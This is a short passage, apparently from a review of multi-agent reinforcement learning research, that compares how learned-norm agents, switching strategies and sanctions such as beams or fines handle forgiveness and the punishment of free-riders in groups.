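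When agents learn norms, whether they forgive an offense depends on whether signs of it are still visible. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents change color according to their recent behavior, so an agent that didn't see the offense can still punish it. Once the offender's color changes back, an agent that judges only by what it currently sees no longer has a reason to disapprove.

Of these designs, only the learned norms have been tested on groups of more than two learning agents. Levine's formula covers any number of players, but his evidence comes from people. The switching methods rely on withdrawing cooperation, which in a larger group also hurts the other contributors. A beam or a fine can single out the free-rider, and a shared rule gives the others a reason to target the same agent.
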